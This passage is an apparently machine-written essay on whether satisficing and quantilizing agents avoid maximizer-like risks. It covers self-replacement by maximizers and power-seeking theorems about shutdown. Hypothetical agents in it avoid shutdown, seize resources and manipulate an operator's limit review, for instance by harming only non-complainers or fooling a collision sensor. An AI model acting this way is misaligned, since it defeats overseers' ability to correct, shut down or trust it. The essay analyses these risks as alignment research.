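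The Arbital entry *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. A satisficer of expected utility is not reflectively stable, because it approves of building another satisficer but may also approve of building a maximizer. A paperclip maximizer is reflectively stable in its goal, since it tries to build only other paperclip maximizers. Arbital's *Other-izing* lists an open problem, which is to find a way of choosing that is neither maximizing nor satisficing, that an agent with limited resources could use, and that the agent would at least approve of keeping.

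### What a target leaves open

By 2015 Armstrong had come to think that the more basic problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. He argued that nothing in its definition requires it to do only the minimum needed to reach its target, though people imagine that it will. Suppose an agent needs to make one paperclip and has a button that makes one. By its own standard, turning the universe into cream cheese and then pressing the button is just as good as only pressing the button. Designers who want the agent to have little effect on the world have to add that requirement.

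Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, describes agents that don't turn into maximizers. Such an agent's expected utility has to lie between a floor q and a ceiling r, so it can't meet the standard by becoming a maximizer if the maximizer would exceed r. For example, a courier that has to earn between 14 and 16 on average can't hand its job to a program that earns 30.

Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers*, from the same year, explains why the ceiling matters. A satisficer in effect maximizes g(E[U]), where g is 0 below the target and 1 at or above it. Since g never falls as expected utility rises, the policy with the highest expected utility is acceptable whenever any policy is. To exclude that policy, the designer needs a function that falls again at some point above the target.

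An agent that aims for an expected value within a range can behave strangely. In one of Armstrong's examples, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. One is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two, aiming for an expected value between 4 and 6. Always taking the better action gives (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 8.3, which is too high. If the agent must fix its choice for each pair in advance and can't randomize, only two of the eight possible plans work. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, and the other does the reverse. Both plans make circular choices, which no maximizer of any utility function would do. The agent may also avoid evidence that could push its estimate out of the range.

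Armstrong concedes that a ceiling doesn't rule out mixing an extreme policy with a useless one. Aspiration-based agents try to avoid this crude way of hitting a target. A courier that mixed policies this way could hand control to a maximizer in half of its runs and stand still in the rest.

### A counting argument about shutdown

A satisficer may be hard to control even if it never modifies any code. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, study how an agent's choice of outcome changes when the utilities of the outcomes are swapped. Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills the character if it goes left, but if it goes right it can reach either a cherry or an apple. More outcomes lie to the right, so more ways of assigning utilities lead the character there. Staying alive gives it more power in the sense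 that it can bring about a wider range of outcomes.

The same reasoning applies to a robot that can either let its operator shut it down or stay on and bring about one of three other outcomes. Assigning the utilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 to these four outcomes in every possible order gives 24 assignments. In each one, a satisficer with a threshold of 5 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 6, while a maximizer always picks the outcome worth 10.

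| Utility of shutdown | Assignments | Satisficer accepts shutdown | Maximizer accepts shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Half the time | Always |
| 6 | 6 | Half the time | Never |
| 3 | 6 | Never | Never |
| 0 | 6 | Never | Never |
| Average | 24 in total | A quarter of the time | A quarter of the time |

On average, the satisficer accepts shutdown exactly as often as the maximizer does. But it is worse when a designer makes shutdown the best outcome, because the maximizer then reliably accepts shutdown while the satisficer still stays on half the time.

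Any rule that looks only at utilities and always picks something will choose each of the four outcomes equally often, averaged over all the assignments, so the robot accepts shutdown in a quarter of cases whatever the threshold is. If staying on gave the robot 99 other outcomes to choose from instead of three, it would accept shutdown in 1 percent of cases.

Turner and Tadepalli call a rule retargetable if, whenever it favours one set of outcomes, swapping some utilities makes it favour a larger set instead. They prove that if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, each made by relabelling outcomes, then at least n times as many utility assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the table, n is 3. For the maximizer, 18 assignments favour staying on and 6 favour shutdown. For the satisficer, 12 favour staying on, none favour shutdown, and the other 12 are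 ties.

In the paper's appendix, Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to agents that minimize utility, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over the possible outcomes. The result also holds for any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

A quantilizer with a uniform base and q = 0.5 picks from the better two of the four outcomes, so it behaves exactly like the satisficer in the table. A base that favours shutdown can change this. Suppose the base accepts shutdown 70 percent of the time and brings about each of the other outcomes 10 percent of the time. At q = 0.5, the quantilizer accepts shutdown with a probability of 100, 80, 60 or 40 percent, depending on whether shutdown ranks first, second, third or last. The average is 70 percent, the same as for the base. But the base protects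 the operator only if the quantilizer isn't too selective. At q = 0.1, whichever outcome ranks first fills the whole quota, and the average falls back to 25 percent.

The theorem concerns agents that choose among outcomes and can then bring them about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A weak agent may be unable to reach most outcomes whatever its reward. For example, DQN, an early learning method, never got out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is hard to explore, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to retarget, and that trained agents will then seek power more often. The theorem would not apply to an agent that accepts shutdown whatever its utilities are, but designers want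 agents they can direct to new tasks.

### Choosing plans by their safety

Jobst Heitzig, whose group works on aspiration-based agents, accepts that the counting argument applies to satisficers and quantilizers. He replies that the agent should choose its plan by explicit safety criteria rather than at random. The criteria could measure, for instance, how much power or how many resources the agent has at each step.

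In the example with four outcomes, suppose the robot takes whichever passing outcome leaves it with the least power. Shutdown passes in 12 of the 24 assignments, and the robot now accepts it in all 12. Its average chance of accepting shutdown rises from a quarter to a half. To raise that chance further, the designer would have to make sure that shutdown counts as good enough for the task, or give shutdown priority over the task.

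Heitzig also doubted that anyone had proved the result for every rule based on expected utility, and suspected that it relied on random choice. The proof in Turner and Tadepalli's appendix does not need random choice, but it assumes that only expected utility affects the decision, so it does not cover a rule that also takes power into account. A comment on Turner's post announcing the paper similarly suggests that an agent willing to accept correction may have to care about means and not just ends.

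A workable measure of power is hard to find. Counting the states an agent can reach may take far too much computation, and Heitzig's group has been looking for approximations. Any such measure is also a proxy, with the weaknesses described earlier.

### How much the theorems show

Philosophers have questioned whether results of this kind reveal much about real agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses on an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal policies, and expects many of the objections to apply to its successors too. One objection is that the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which falls far short of disempowering humanity, just as people like money and open options but few would rob a bank.

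Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the way the theorem counts outcomes. A designer could replace the single shutdown state with a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If the robot above had nine such states in place of one, they would make up nine of its twelve outcomes, and a rule based on utilities would choose one of them three quarters of the time. If real agents behaved like this, the danger would be easy to fix. If they would instead treat the nine similar states as one, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to behaviour, both here and in the original argument.

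Thorstad also argues that swapped utilities don't indicate what an agent is likely to value. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could have had these values the other way round, but their upbringing and moral sense make that very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more utility assignments that favour a crime without making a crime any more likely. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes a related complaint about theorems that assume almost nothing about an agent's designers. At most, these theorems show that designers need to use some judgement.

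This objection is a good reason not to read the quarter in the table as a forecast. The quarter is a share of possible utility assignments, and designers don't choose utilities at random. Turner and Tadepalli list cases their results don't cover, including agents whose goals match human interests. But the objection doesn't show that satisficing is any safer than maximizing. If a real satisficer accepts shutdown, it will be because its designers chose its utilities well or trained it on good examples, and the same choices would help a maximizer.

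*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the argument that AI agents will tend to seek power. It considers expected utility maximizers with randomly generated goals. Such an agent is more likely to take one choice over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If a choice expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and will even run a small risk to do so. However, most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so they can't be ranked this way. Tarsney thinks the tendency to seek power will predict behaviour better for agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

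Tarsney's proofs assume a maximizer, and satisficing makes a difference here. Suppose a courier without a cost limit could raise its reward from 30 to 40 by seizing a rival's charging station, with a 1 percent chance of wrecking itself and earning nothing. A maximizer would try, because the expected reward is 0.99 × 40 = 39.6, which is more than 30. A satisficer with a target of 15 doesn't need to take the risk, because it can earn 30 without the station. It might still take the risk, since 39.6 also meets the target. A low target removes the incentive to gain power, but the agent needs a further rule to keep it from doing so anyway.

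### Influence over the limit itself

The constraint J_c ≤ d restricts what an agent does while d is in force, but it doesn't stop the agent from trying to change d. An agent that meets its limit perfectly can still have an incentive to get the limit raised. Under a binding limit of 25, the maximizing courier earns 20 units of reward per run. If its operator raised the limit to 35, the courier could drive fast in three quarters of its runs and earn 25. It would therefore gain from any way of getting the limit raised to 35 that lost it less than 5 units per run.

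Suppose the operator reviews the limit every year and raises it if few customers have complained. The courier could then drive carefully past the houses of people who complain and scrape the cars of people who don't. Its cost would stay at 25, and the following year it would get a higher limit. Fooling the collision sensor, as described earlier, has much the same effect.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem. An agent that learns its values from people is also supposed to act on the values it has now, so it has a motive to manipulate the learning. Armstrong presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem. A rough counterpart for the courier would subtract 5 units of reward per run if the limit rose from 25 to 35. The courier could then earn at most 20 under either limit, so it would gain nothing by influencing the review.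 To calculate the right correction, the operator would have to know what the courier could earn under each limit.

A modest task target also helps. A courier with a target of 15 already leaves slack, so it gains nothing from a higher limit. With a target of 25, it would fall short under a limit of 25, and raising the limit to 35 would be one way to succeed. An agent that can't quite reach "good enough" within its limit has much the same reason to raise the limit as a maximizer does.

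### Designs that the argument reaches

Whether Armstrong's argument applies depends on what exactly the agent counts as good enough.

| The agent's standard | Would replacing itself with a maximizer pass? |
|---|---|
| Expected reward at or above a target | Yes, if the target is within reach and the change isn't too expensive |
| The first good enough option it finds | Only if it examines that option first |
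| The highest expected value of a capped utility | It is already a maximizer |
| Expected reward within a range | Not if the maximizer would exceed the range, but a gamble on one could pass |
| A random draw from the top fraction q of a base | Yes, but with a probability of at most 1/q times the base's |
| The highest reward under a cost limit | It already maximizes reward, so the question is whether it keeps the limit |

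*Mild optimization* singles out quantilizers as agents that aren't indifferent between staying as they are and rewriting themselves as maximizers. If people in the agent's position would start building a maximizer once in 10,000 cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so in at most 1 percent of cases. That could be too often for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day.

Most agents in the experiments on constrained training maximize reward under a cost limit. The main risk with such agents is that the cost omits some of the harm they cause. If it counts only the courier's own collisions, the courier could hire a second courier to drive fast on its behalf, and the resulting harm would not appear in J_c. The designer can fix this by also counting harm done by anything the courier builds, hires or instructs, provided that someone can trace the harm.

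The argument doesn't apply to agents that can't change or create programs. The simulated robots of Tomilin and colleagues send commands to wheels and legs, and the satisficing bandits of Michel and colleagues choose from a fixed list of options. None of them could build a maximizer, so these results can't show whether a satisficing agent would keep satisficing if it could write and run code.
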